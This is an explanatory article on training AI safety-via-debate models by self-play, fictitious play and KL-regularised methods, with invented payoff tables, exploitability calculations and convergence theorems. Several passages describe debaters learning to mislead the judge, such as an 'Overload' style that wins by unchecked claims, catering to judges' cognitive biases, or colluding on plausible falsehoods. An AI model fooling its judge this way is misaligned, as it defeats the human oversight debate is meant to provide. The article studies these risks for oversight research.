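# Self-play, fictitious play and population methods for training debaters

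## Debate as a game between two trained models

AI safety debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that the people supervising them cannot answer, or even check, unaided. Two models argue about a question, a judge picks the winner, and the verdict is the training signal that makes each model better at winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when language models were still too weak to try it. The word "debate" now also covers looser arrangements in which several already trained models discuss a question before answering.

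Debate is meant to address a limit of human feedback. People can reward a good answer only when they can recognise one, and they may miss a subtle flaw. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be wrong, so the first model needs a chance to reply, and that reply may need a reply. Irving and colleagues end this regress by letting the two opponents pick out a single line of argument and follow it to a point the judge can settle.

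### How a verdict becomes a reward

Both models, the debaters, receive the same question, and each states an answer. Their answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. Each debater is trained to maximize its own probability of winning. The game is zero-sum because one debater's gain is the other's loss.

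Irving and colleagues proposed a human judge, with a model trained to predict human verdicts judging most debates because human time is expensive. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a smaller language model as judge and kept its weights frozen while the debaters trained. They sampled eight verdicts per debate and rewarded each debater with the fraction in its favour, so a debater favoured by six verdicts received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. These rewards sum to one rather than zero, but the equilibria are the same because adding a constant to a player's payoff doesn't change its incentives.

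Irving and colleagues deliberately gave the debaters opposing interests. They argued against rewarding both whenever both seem honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to write into the reward, and two debaters with a shared reward could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. Their game doesn't assign sides, so both debaters may defend the same answer, and it doesn't reward falsehood as such. After training, the user can ask a question and take the opening answer without running the debate.

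The proposal rests on an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One of the paper's examples shows how this could work. Alice claims to know how many primes lie below some huge number, a count the judge can't compute. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. This works only if Bob picks a half with a false count, because otherwise Alice defends a true count and her false total stands.

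The argument for debate therefore depends on optimal play. Irving and colleagues proved that under optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, computation that stays feasible as questions grow) can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks answers directly can settle only questions in NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. Training can at best approximate optimal play, and the 2018 paper did not test how closely. In its one experiment, two players argued over which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing six pixels to a weak classifier. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% with debate. But the players were not trained. Their moves came from a tree search that ran 10,000 simulated continuations per move with full access to the judge, and one player was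 assigned to lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, which trains a model against its own current version, would find similar play in language, but they knew of no theory that guaranteed it.

### Two candidate answers, or one answer and a critic

The two debaters in the game just described have the same job, so one set of weights can play both sides, which keeps the opponents evenly matched in ability. Turn order can still give one side an advantage, as moving second did in the digit game. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous statements, a pair of debates with the order swapped, or a handicap like the extra points the second player receives in Go. With the order balanced, the debate is symmetric, and a debater playing a copy of itself wins 50% of the time by construction.

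In proposer–critic debate, the proposer gives the only candidate solution, the critic attacks it, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both roles under different prompts, and in one variant let the proposer answer the critique before the verdict. The format suits open-ended tasks, where two strong models would often propose similar solutions and have little to argue about.

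It also drops part of the 2018 design, because only the proposer is free to choose its position. The critic's reward is one minus the proposer's, so a critic that confirms a correct solution loses reward whenever the judge believes the critic. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, but a prompt sets where training starts and doesn't change the reward.

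Unequal roles also make win rates harder to interpret. If most solutions are right and the judge is competent, the proposer should win most debates, but nobody knows in advance how many. A proposer that wins 70% may be playing well or may be facing a poor critic. Telling these apart requires a reference point other than 50%, which game theory provides.

### Three invented debating styles

A *policy* is a player's complete way of acting. For a language model, it consists of the weights and the role prompt, so the same weights with two different prompts make two policies. If each policy is treated as a single move, a table of win rates between policies can represent the game, despite the enormous number of possible transcripts.

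Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that debaters before a judge can choose from three policies. *Evidence* (E) supports its answer with material the judge can check. *Overload* (O) makes more claims than anyone can check. *Rebuttal* (C) goes through the opponent's case line by line. Overload beats Evidence in 60% of debates because this judge mistakes volume for support. Rebuttal beats Overload in 80% by refuting its unsupported claims one by one. Evidence beats Rebuttal in 70% because Rebuttal finds little to refute in sound claims and makes no case of its own. The table gives the row policy's win rate in percentage points above 50.

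| | against E | against O | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **E** | 0 | −10 | +20 |
| **O** | +10 | 0 | −30 |
| **C** | −20 | +30 | 0 |

A *best response* is the policy that wins most often against a given fixed opponent. Here Overload is the best response to Evidence, Rebuttal to Overload, and Evidence to Rebuttal. This cycle makes the game *non-transitive*, like rock-paper-scissors. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, so a single ranking can order all the policies. No ranking fits the table above, because it would have to place each style above itself.

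Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any symmetric game of this kind splits into a transitive part and a purely cyclic one. Most real games contain some of both. In this example, Evidence and Rebuttal each win 53.3% of debates and Overload wins 43.3%, averaged over all three opponents (including a copy of itself). Overload is therefore ten points below the other two in the transitive part. Subtracting that part leaves an even cycle in which each style beats the next by 20 points.

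Cycles could arise in debate even though debaters who take turns see everything their opponents have said. Go has no cycles under perfect play, but Irving and colleagues noted that a model of limited capacity can make such a game behave like one with hidden information, and Balduzzi and colleagues observed that cycles often arise in games of that sort. Evidence from language-model judges is mixed. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from trios of models and found non-transitive preferences on roughly 4 to 8% of instructions. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the share was 21 to 23%. But when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and showed every pair in both orders, no cycle remained among the 20 models they compared. The study used single answers from ready-made models, whereas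 debate training selects for whatever beats the current opponent, and a cycle as strong as the invented one remains an assumption.

### Mixed strategies and equilibrium

A debater who always uses one style loses to an opponent who knows which style it is. A player can avoid this with a *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over policies from which the player draws one for each debate. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, mixed or not, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

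To find the equilibrium here, look for a mixture against which all three styles do equally well. Let *e*, *o* and *c* be the probabilities of Evidence, Overload and Rebuttal. Against the mixture,

- Evidence scores −10*o* + 20*c*,
- Overload scores 10*e* − 30*c*,
- Rebuttal scores −20*e* + 30*o*.

Setting all of these to zero gives *o* = 2*c* and *e* = 3*c*. The probabilities add up to one, so the mixture is Evidence 1/2, Overload 1/3 and Rebuttal 1/6. Both players use this mixture at equilibrium, and no other mixture passes the test.

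Overload has the worst average record but receives twice the weight of Rebuttal, because in a three-way cycle each style's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. 30 points separate Overload from Rebuttal, 20 separate Evidence from Rebuttal, and 10 separate Overload from Evidence, so Evidence gets a weight of 1/2, Overload 1/3 and Rebuttal 1/6. Rebuttal gets the least weight because its main use is to beat Overload, and Overload has only a small edge over Evidence.

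In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a fixed average result, the *game value*, against every possible opponent. In a symmetric debate, that value is a 50% win rate. However, an equilibrium strategy is not guaranteed to exploit weak opponents. The mixture above wins exactly half its debates against a player who always chooses Overload, whereas pure Rebuttal would win 80%.

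### Exploitability

Trained debaters will rarely sit exactly at equilibrium, so one needs a measure of how far off they are. *Exploitability* comes from freezing both players and asking how much a best-responding replacement could gain on each side. Let *u* be player 1's win rate in percent, and let hats mark the frozen strategies:

$$\text{exploitability} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\max_{\sigma_1} u(\sigma_1, \hat\sigma_2) - \min_{\sigma_2} u(\hat\sigma_1, \sigma_2)\right]$$

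The first term is the highest win rate any player 1 can achieve against the frozen player 2. The second is the lowest win rate any player 2 can force on the frozen player 1. At a Nash equilibrium the two are equal and exploitability is zero. Their difference is the sum of the two best responses' gains relative to the game value, and half of it is the average gain per role. The game value cancels out, so calculating the difference doesn't require knowing it, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Approximate Exploitability*.

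This solves the earlier problem with unequal roles, because exploitability can be calculated without knowing the fair win rate for proposers. Suppose the proposer that wins 70% of its debates would win 76% if it were retrained against the frozen critic, and 64% if the critic were retrained against the frozen proposer. Exploitability is then (76 − 64)/2 = 6 points.

For the three styles, with both players using the same strategy, the formula gives:

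| Frozen strategy | Best response | Its win rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Evidence | Overload | 60% | 10 points |
| Always Overload | Rebuttal | 80% | 30 points |
| Always Rebuttal | Evidence | 70% | 20 points |
| One third each | Evidence or Rebuttal | 53.3% | 3.3 points |
| Equilibrium mixture | any | 50% | 0 |

Evidence and Rebuttal have the same average record, but Rebuttal is twice as exploitable. Even mixing the styles without using the table removes most of the weakness of any single style.

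Published exploitability figures aren't always comparable, because conventions differ. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) halves the sum of the two players' gains, as we do here, whereas *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) doesn't, which would turn the 10 points for pure Evidence into 20. With three policies, we can read the best response off a table, but with language models we have to train an attacker to approximate it, so any measured value depends on how good that attacker was.

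### The same game under another judge

One third of the equilibrium mixture is Overload, a style that consists of unchecked claims. Two debaters could reach this equilibrium with zero exploitability and still mislead the judge in a large share of debates. The cause is one entry in the table, the judge's 60% preference for Overload over Evidence. If Evidence won 60% of those debates instead, it would beat both other styles, the cycle would disappear, and always playing Evidence would be the equilibrium.

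Real judges can have weaknesses of this kind. In the 2026 study *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, people judged debates where one side used a rhetorical bias.

Judges who based their decisions on inconsistencies in a debater's story sided with the biased debater in 2 of 8 cases. All other judges did so in 119 of 188, or 63%. Eight cases are too few to justify recommending that way of judging, but debaters could learn in training to cater to a preference like the one the other judges showed.

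In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask a developer to argue separately that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game and that a system at such an equilibrium makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. Better training can support only the first claim. The second depends on the judge and the rules of the debate, and it can fail even with a careful judge, for instance when a false argument contains a flaw that neither debater has the computing power to find.

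## Self-play: training against the current opponent

In self-play, one model argues both sides of every debate and learns from both, so training needs no stored opponents. More elaborate methods differ from self-play mainly in whom the learner trains against.

### One update, step by step

1. Draw a batch of questions.
2. On each question, run a group of debates, say eight, between two copies of the current model under their role prompts. The copies sample their words at random, so the eight debates differ.
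3. Send each transcript to the judge and record a reward for both sides.
4. From each side's reward, subtract the average reward of the same role on the same question. The difference is the *advantage*.
5. Adjust the weights so that statements with a positive advantage become more probable and statements with a negative advantage less so.
6. Discard the debates and start again, with the updated model on both sides.

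Steps 4 and 5 together are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_i \left(r_i - \bar r_{\text{role}(i)}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

Here θ is the weights, η is a small step size, and *i* runs over every side of every debate. *y*ᵢ is what that side said, *r*ᵢ is its reward, and *r̄* is the average reward for its role. The opponent's statements count as part of the situation, so the gradient changes only the probability of the side's own words. This is a *policy-gradient method*. The most common such method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

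The averages are computed separately for each role because one role may be easier to win than the other. Suppose the proposer wins six of eight debates on a question. A single average over all sixteen rewards would always be 0.5, since the two rewards in each debate sum to one, so every winner would get an advantage of +0.5 and every loser −0.5. The proposer's advantages would total +2 and the critic's −2, and the update would make proposer text more probable overall and critic text less probable, regardless of quality. With separate averages of 0.75 for the proposer and 0.25 for the critic, a winning proposer gets +0.25 and a losing one −0.75, while a winning critic gets +0.75 and a losing one −0.25. The advantages within each role then sum to zero, so the update depends only on differences between debaters in the same role.

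Pooling the roles adds noise but doesn't bias the update, because subtracting a constant from all rewards leaves the expected update unchanged. In this example, using a separate average for each role lowers the mean squared advantage from 0.25 to 0.19. If the proposer won seven of eight debates, it would fall to 0.11. In a symmetric debate, the first and second speakers can be treated as the two roles if the order matters.

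### Best responses that run in a circle

After each update, the learner faces a different opponent from the one it has just learned to beat. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, describe this moving target as a general obstacle when several agents learn at once. Suppose, with the three debating styles, that the debater starts with Evidence and trains in each round until it finds a best response to its previous version. It moves to Overload, then to Rebuttal, then back to Evidence, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Its exploitability goes from 10 points to 30, to 20 and back to 10.

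The usual progress checks wouldn't reveal this. The debater necessarily wins 50% against its own copy, and each new version beats the previous one, winning 60%, 80% and 70% of debates. A developer who compared only neighbouring checkpoints would see steady improvement.

Real updates are much smaller than a jump to a best response, but small steps don't remove the problem. Let the debater mix the styles with probabilities *p*ᵢ, and let *u*ᵢ be style *i*'s score against that mixture. A standard small-step rule multiplies each *p*ᵢ by $e^{\eta u_i}$ and rescales. We can measure the distance to the equilibrium mixture with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide. The equilibrium mixture scores zero against any opponent in this game, so one update changes the distance by exactly

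$$\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{\eta u_i}$$

A mixture also scores zero against itself, so the *u*ᵢ average to zero, and the expression is then positive unless every *u*ᵢ is zero. Each update therefore takes the debater further from equilibrium, so it spirals outward however small the step. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that unmodified policy-gradient self-play tends to cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in games with hidden information, and can end in policies that are as exploitable as possible.

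### Averaged play converges, the latest policy may not

The average strategy over the same run can still be good. A player's *regret* is how much more the player would have scored by always using the single policy that was best in hindsight. If both players' regret per round shrinks to zero in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. The small-step rule meets this condition. With three styles and a suitable step size, regret per round after *T* updates is at most √(ln 3 / (2*T*)), or about 0.7 percentage points after 10,000 updates. A debater that drew one of its 10,000 past mixtures at random for each debate would therefore be less than one point exploitable, even though the current mixture moved away from equilibrium throughout the run.

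Averaging does not make every learning rule converge to the equilibrium. The debater that switches between best responses spends a third of its time on each style, but the equilibrium shares are unequal, so its average remains exploitable by 3.3 points however long training runs. Fictitious play still uses full best responses but computes them against the average of past play, which restores convergence.

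The average strategy is awkward to use with large models. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls it prohibitive to store and run all historical language models. Averaging the weights takes far less storage and compute, but a network with averaged weights doesn't in general play the average strategy, so the theorem doesn't apply. Weight averaging can still help. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain policy-gradient self-play to train an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The agent was consistently stronger with a moving average of its weights than with the latest weights. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, so self-play can produce strong play without any of the fixes described below. However, the humans still won 26% and 36% of those games, and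 match results don't measure exploitability.

### Mixing in past opponents

One fix is to train against old checkpoints part of the time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach in OpenAI Five, which played a five-against-five video game. The latest version played itself in 80% of training games and a past version in the other 20%. This was meant to prevent "strategy collapse", where an agent forgets how to handle most opponents because it needs only a few strategies to beat its latest predecessor.

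The chance *p*ᵢ of drawing past opponent *i* was proportional to $e^{q_i}$, where *q*ᵢ was that opponent's quality score. Every ten iterations the current weights joined the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. When the current agent beat a past opponent, that opponent's score fell by 0.01/(*Np*ᵢ), where *N* is the size of the pool. Dividing by *p*ᵢ makes up for unlikely opponents playing fewer games. When the agent lost, the score stayed the same. Opponents that had become easy therefore dropped out of training, while old versions that could still win remained.

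OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0. Berner and colleagues then opened it to the public for four days to see whether unusual play could consistently exploit it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting games that humans abandoned, and 29 teams beat it at least once. The public trial is a better test than a single match, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the 20%, since the team chose many details without full ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time).

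In the invented game, 20% would be too little to break the circle of best responses. Against an opponent who plays Evidence in 80% of debates and divides the rest equally among the three styles, Overload still scores 6.7 points above even, and Evidence only 0.7. The other two best responses in the circle also stay the same. Training against old opponents penalizes forgetting, but no theorem ensures that including a fixed share of them leads to equilibrium. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, regard training against past versions as a helpful trick that lacks theoretical foundations and is hard to tune. DeepMind's AlphaStar project compared plain self-play with several other ways of choosing opponents, and this comparison led to league training.

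### Penalising distance from a reference policy

The other repair keeps the current opponent and changes the reward. The learner pays a *KL penalty*, a cost proportional to the KL divergence between its policy and a fixed reference policy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, analysed a version called magnetic mirror descent, with the update

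$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[q_t(a)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

The first term is the expected score against the current opponent. The second pulls the policy toward the reference ρ (the "magnet") with strength α. The third keeps the new policy close to the old one, with the step size set by η. The pull toward ρ grows with distance, and it outweighs the outward drift of ordinary self-play if the steps are small enough (η ≤ α/*L*², where *L* is the largest absolute payoff in the table). The distance to the solution then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per update, and the latest policy itself converges. This guarantee does not hold without the pull toward ρ (α = 0).

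However, the policy converges to the equilibrium of a different game in which both players are also rewarded for resembling the reference. The table gives that equilibrium for the three styles and its exploitability in the original game, with win rates on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reference policy | α | Evidence / Overload / Rebuttal, % (rounded) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal shares | 0.1 | 48 / 24 / 28 | 3.2 points |
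| equal shares | 0.02 | 52 / 30 / 18 | 0.7 points |
| 80% Overload, 10% each for the others | 0.1 | 19 / 45 / 37 | 9.7 points |
| 80% Overload, 10% each for the others | 0.02 | 44 / 31 / 25 | 1.8 points |

A weaker penalty gives a less exploitable result but slower convergence. At the largest permitted step size, the distance is guaranteed to halve within seven updates for α = 0.1 and within about 156 for α = 0.02. If the reference is a starting model with a bad habit, a debater that stays close to it keeps much of that habit, even when an opponent could exploit it.

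There are two ways to reduce this bias during training. One is to lower α and the step size gradually. The other is to move the reference. DeepNash, the agent that Perolat and colleagues built for the board game Stratego, moves it in a loop called regularised Nash dynamics:

1. Change the reward. A player loses reward for moves that are more probable under its policy than under the reference, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum.
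2. Train by self-play in the changed game until the policy settles at a fixed point.
3. Make that fixed point the new reference and repeat.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the loop with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. Their example starts from a reference that shows heads 99.9% of the time. After one pass, the players show heads 89.6% and 26.3% of the time, still far from equilibrium. The sequence of fixed points provably converges to an equilibrium of the original game, at least in simple games where the calculation is exact.

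Stratego is too large for that proof to apply directly, and computing a best response is intractable, so DeepNash's exploitability is unknown. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against expert humans, with extra steps that removed improbable moves and obvious mistakes. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which uses strong penalties and large updates early in training, then weak penalties and small updates later. It beat the most decorated Stratego player 15–1 with four draws, although he had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that it would not adapt. Ataraxos also searches ahead during play, so self-play alone doesn't account for the result.

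Theory for learned policies lags behind these systems. The exponential convergence rate for magnetic mirror descent applies to exact updates on a whole strategy. When its inventors applied the update separately at each decision, as reinforcement learning does, they observed convergence but had no proof. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that one policy-gradient method reaches the equilibrium of a regularised game in this setting. The proof covers the best policy of the run, which may not be the last, so a developer would still have to find it.

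*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Munos, Valko and colleagues, applies the same idea to text. It treats two answers to a prompt as moves in a symmetric game, with a model of human preferences as the judge. This is roughly a debate with one statement per side. The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the initial policy, formed by multiplying powers of their probabilities. The last policy converges to the regularised equilibrium, so there is no need to store past models. This guarantee, too, is for policies written out as tables, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the convergence rate as polynomial, which is slower than exponential.

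### Tuned self-play against fictitious play and double oracle

If a penalty can stop the cycling, ordinary policy-gradient methods with a suitable penalty might do as well as methods designed specifically for games. Rudolph and colleagues tested this on five games with hidden information. They used Liar's Dice, two versions of tic-tac-toe, and two versions of the board game Hex on a 3×3 board. In the tic-tac-toe and Hex games, players can't see each other's moves. Each of the five games has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, which is large for this kind of research but small enough to compute exploitability exactly in 30 to 90 seconds, without training an attacker.

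The study compared seven algorithms. Three were generic policy-gradient methods, namely PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. The others were NFSP, a neural form of fictitious play; PSRO, which follows the double-oracle scheme by training best responses to the equilibrium of a growing set of policies; ESCHER, a neural form of counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard tabular method for solving games; and R-NaD, the algorithm behind DeepNash. Every algorithm had the same network size, 10 million training steps and a tuning budget of 50 settings per game, with three runs per setting. The five best settings then got ten fresh runs each. In total, the experiments took 7,000 runs and over 345,000 CPU hours.

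The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability and were roughly equal to one another. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive, and PSRO rarely was, though it found equilibria in some runs of one Hex game. Scores in these games run from −1 to 1, so the worst possible exploitability is 1, which corresponds to 50 win-rate points. In the four board games, the median PSRO setting had an exploitability between 0.99 and 1. A setting at the cutoff for the best tenth had one between 0.72 and 0.80, or 36 to 40 points. Training each best response for longer made these figures worse, perhaps because the fixed budget then allowed fewer rounds. Magnetic mirror descent reached about 0.14 in one tic-tac-toe game and 0.20 in one Hex game, or 7 and 10 points, though both figures are approximate and may be too low.

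Much of the difference comes from the size of the *entropy bonus*, which rewards randomness in a policy and works much like a KL penalty toward the uniform policy. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, whereas popular software libraries set the coefficient between 0 and 0.01. This helps explain why PPO looked unsuitable for such games before. In the 2022 experiments on magnetic mirror descent, PPO with default settings didn't reliably become less exploitable with training. A coefficient of 0.01 worked best in OpenAI Five's test, but that test measured skill ratings rather than exploitability.

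Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games resemble one another, and they tested only one algorithm from each rival family, leaving out dozens of PSRO variants. Preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms were still improving at 10 million steps, so more training could change their ranking.

### From small games to debate

The comparison weakens one argument for population methods, that self-play must fail wherever strategies can cycle, but it doesn't show which training method suits debaters. The networks in the study had three layers and learned from scratch, which puts methods that need many best responses at a disadvantage because each response starts with few skills. A language-model debater begins with most of its skills, so each best response may take less compute to train.

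The most useful setting also transfers poorly to language models. A uniform reference is sensible when a player has nine squares to choose from, but a language model pulled toward uniform probabilities over words would produce gibberish. Its reference is normally the model from which training started, and the lower half of the table above shows the risk of that choice. Cycling may also have a different cause in debate, since in the five games it comes from concealed moves and dice, which debates usually lack. The Stratego results show that regularised self-play can scale far beyond small games, but Stratego's rules determine the winner. In a judged debate, a debater can also gain by finding arguments that fool the judge, and a penalty that steadies training doesn't stop both copies from learning them.

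## Fictitious play: training against the average of past opponents

Fictitious play still uses full best responses, which made the self-play debater cycle, but it changes the opponent. Each new policy learns to beat the average of everything the opponent has played so far, not just its latest version. The play is called "fictitious" because each player acts as if the opponent had a fixed strategy, although the opponent is adapting too (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

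### Brown's procedure and Robinson's theorem

George Brown proposed the method in 1951 as a way to solve zero-sum games by repeated calculation. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, describe the version in which both players move at once:

1. In the first round, each player picks any policy.
2. Each player counts how often the opponent has used each policy and divides by the number of rounds. The result is a mixed strategy, the opponent's average so far.
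3. Each player picks a best response to that average. If several policies tie, any of them will do.
4. The players add these choices to the counts and return to step 2.

Adding a best response *b* after *t* rounds moves a player's average from $\bar x_t$ to

$$\bar x_{t+1} = \frac{t}{t+1}\,\bar x_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,b$$

so each new policy changes the average less than the one before.

Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the exploitability of the two averages goes to zero in every two-player zero-sum game, for any starting choice and any way of breaking ties. Her theorem doesn't guarantee that the averages themselves converge. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, showed that in certain games with many equilibria, a player's average keeps wandering among them under every tie-breaking rule. This doesn't harm a debater, since all those equilibria are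 unexploitable, but it means that a developer can't wait for the mixture to stop changing before ending training.

### The three styles again

Suppose both debaters start with Evidence and break ties in the order Evidence, Overload, Rebuttal. The game is symmetric, so they make the same choice every round and we need only one set of counts. For each style, we also keep a running total of the points it would have scored against all past rounds. The style with the highest total is the best response for the next round, and exploitability is that total divided by the number of rounds so far.

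After round 1, Overload leads with 10 points, so it is played in round 2. It then ties with Rebuttal and is played again in round 3 because of the tie-breaking order. Rebuttal is played in rounds 4 to 6, and Evidence in rounds 7 and 8. After 8 rounds, Evidence and Rebuttal have each been played three times and Overload twice. The leading total is 40 points, so exploitability is 40/8 = 5 points.

Evidence then stays the best response until round 19. The three rounds of Rebuttal had left Overload 120 points behind Evidence, and each round of Evidence closes the gap by only 10 points. Overload therefore needs twelve rounds to draw level and a thirteenth to move ahead, because Evidence wins ties. The counts are then 14, 2 and 3, and exploitability is 2.6 points.

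| Rounds | Style played | Counts E / O / C | Leading total | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence | 1 / 0 / 0 | 10 | 10 points |
| 2–3 | Overload | 1 / 2 / 0 | 40 | 13.3 points |
| 4–6 | Rebuttal | 1 / 2 / 3 | 40 | 6.7 points |
| 7–19 | Evidence | 14 / 2 / 3 | 50 | 2.6 points |
| 20–29 | Overload | 14 / 12 / 3 | 80 | 2.8 points |
| 30–36 | Rebuttal | 14 / 12 / 10 | 80 | 2.2 points |
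| 37–61 | Evidence | 39 / 12 / 10 | 90 | 1.5 points |

The debater still cycles through the styles in the same order as in self-play, but it stays with each one longer. The long run of Evidence shows why exploitability falls slowly. A style scores nothing against itself, so Evidence's total stays at 40 while it is the best response, and exploitability falls only because the same 40 points are spread over more rounds. The leading total never goes down, and it rises by 10 points at each switch to Overload and by 30 at each switch to Rebuttal. The other styles are then further behind the leader, so each style's next run is longer than its last.

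From the second circuit on, each run of Evidence is 12 rounds longer than the previous one, each run of Overload 8 and each run of Rebuttal 4. These increments are in the ratio 3:2:1, as in the equilibrium mixture, so the counts approach that mixture. The leading total grows by 40 per circuit, while the number of rounds grows with the square of the number of circuits. Exploitability after *t* rounds is therefore roughly 11.5/√*t* points. It falls below one point for good after about 160 rounds and below a tenth of a point after about 13,600.

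### How slow it can get

Robinson's proof also implies that if the players have *m* and *n* policies, exploitability shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$, up to a constant. With three policies each, this rate is $t^{-1/4}$, so halving exploitability could take 16 times as many rounds. With ten policies each, it could take 262,144 times as many.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in every game, so that halving exploitability takes only four times as many rounds. Exploitability falls at this rate in the three-styles example, and *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proved the rate for a family of weighted rock-paper-scissors games that includes it. The proof allows any tie-breaking rule but requires both players to start from the same strategy.

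Karlin's conjecture is false in general. Daskalakis and Pan used a game in which both players name a number from 1 to *n* and the first player scores if the numbers match. Ties between best responses are common in this game, and if an adversary breaks each tie in the most harmful way, the convergence rate drops to $t^{-1/n}$. The construction nests a slow run with two numbers inside a run with three, and so on. This slow rate depends on the adversary. In 2021, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that Karlin's rate holds in the same game when each player breaks ties in a fixed order. That left open whether the conjecture holds in general when ties are not broken adversarially.

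Fictitious play can converge slowly however ties are broken. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) constructs a game with ten policies per player in which no ties occur after the first round and fictitious play still converges at a rate of only $t^{-1/3}$. The game couples three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and the coupling cancels earlier progress, so each copy behaves as if it had just started.

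Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to a rate of $t^{-1/k}$ for every whole number *k* from 2 upwards, again without ties after the first round, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. No single power of *t* therefore bounds the rate in all games. Their game has 20 policies per player for *k* = 4 and 76 for *k* = 8, where halving exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds. Which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate remains an open question.

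These slow games were hard to find, and a debate game may not resemble them. In preliminary simulations by Daskalakis and Pan, with random payoffs and random tie-breaking, convergence looked as fast as Karlin had conjectured. The early rows of the table are probably a better guide to the difficulty of training debaters. If each round is a full training run, a developer may manage only a few dozen. After 36 rounds of exact best responses, the three-style average is still exploitable by 2.2 points.

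### Approximate best responses are enough

Reinforcement learning doesn't find exact best responses. Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, proved that it doesn't have to. They allow any process of the form

$$\sigma_{n+1} \in (1-\alpha_{n+1})\,\sigma_n + \alpha_{n+1}\left(b_{\epsilon_n}(\sigma_n) + M_{n+1}\right)$$

Here σₙ holds both players' averages after *n* rounds, and $b_{\epsilon_n}(\sigma_n)$ is the set of responses that fall at most εₙ short of the best score. The weight of the new response is α, and *M* is noise in the update. In two-player zero-sum games the averages still approach the set of equilibria if

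- the shortfall εₙ goes to zero, at any speed;
- the weights αₙ go to zero but add up to infinity;
- the noise averages out over time.

The proof compares the process with an idealised version in continuous time, in which the averages always move straight toward the current best responses and converge to equilibrium. As its steps shrink, the real process follows the idealised one more and more closely, and errors that shrink to zero don't change where it converges.

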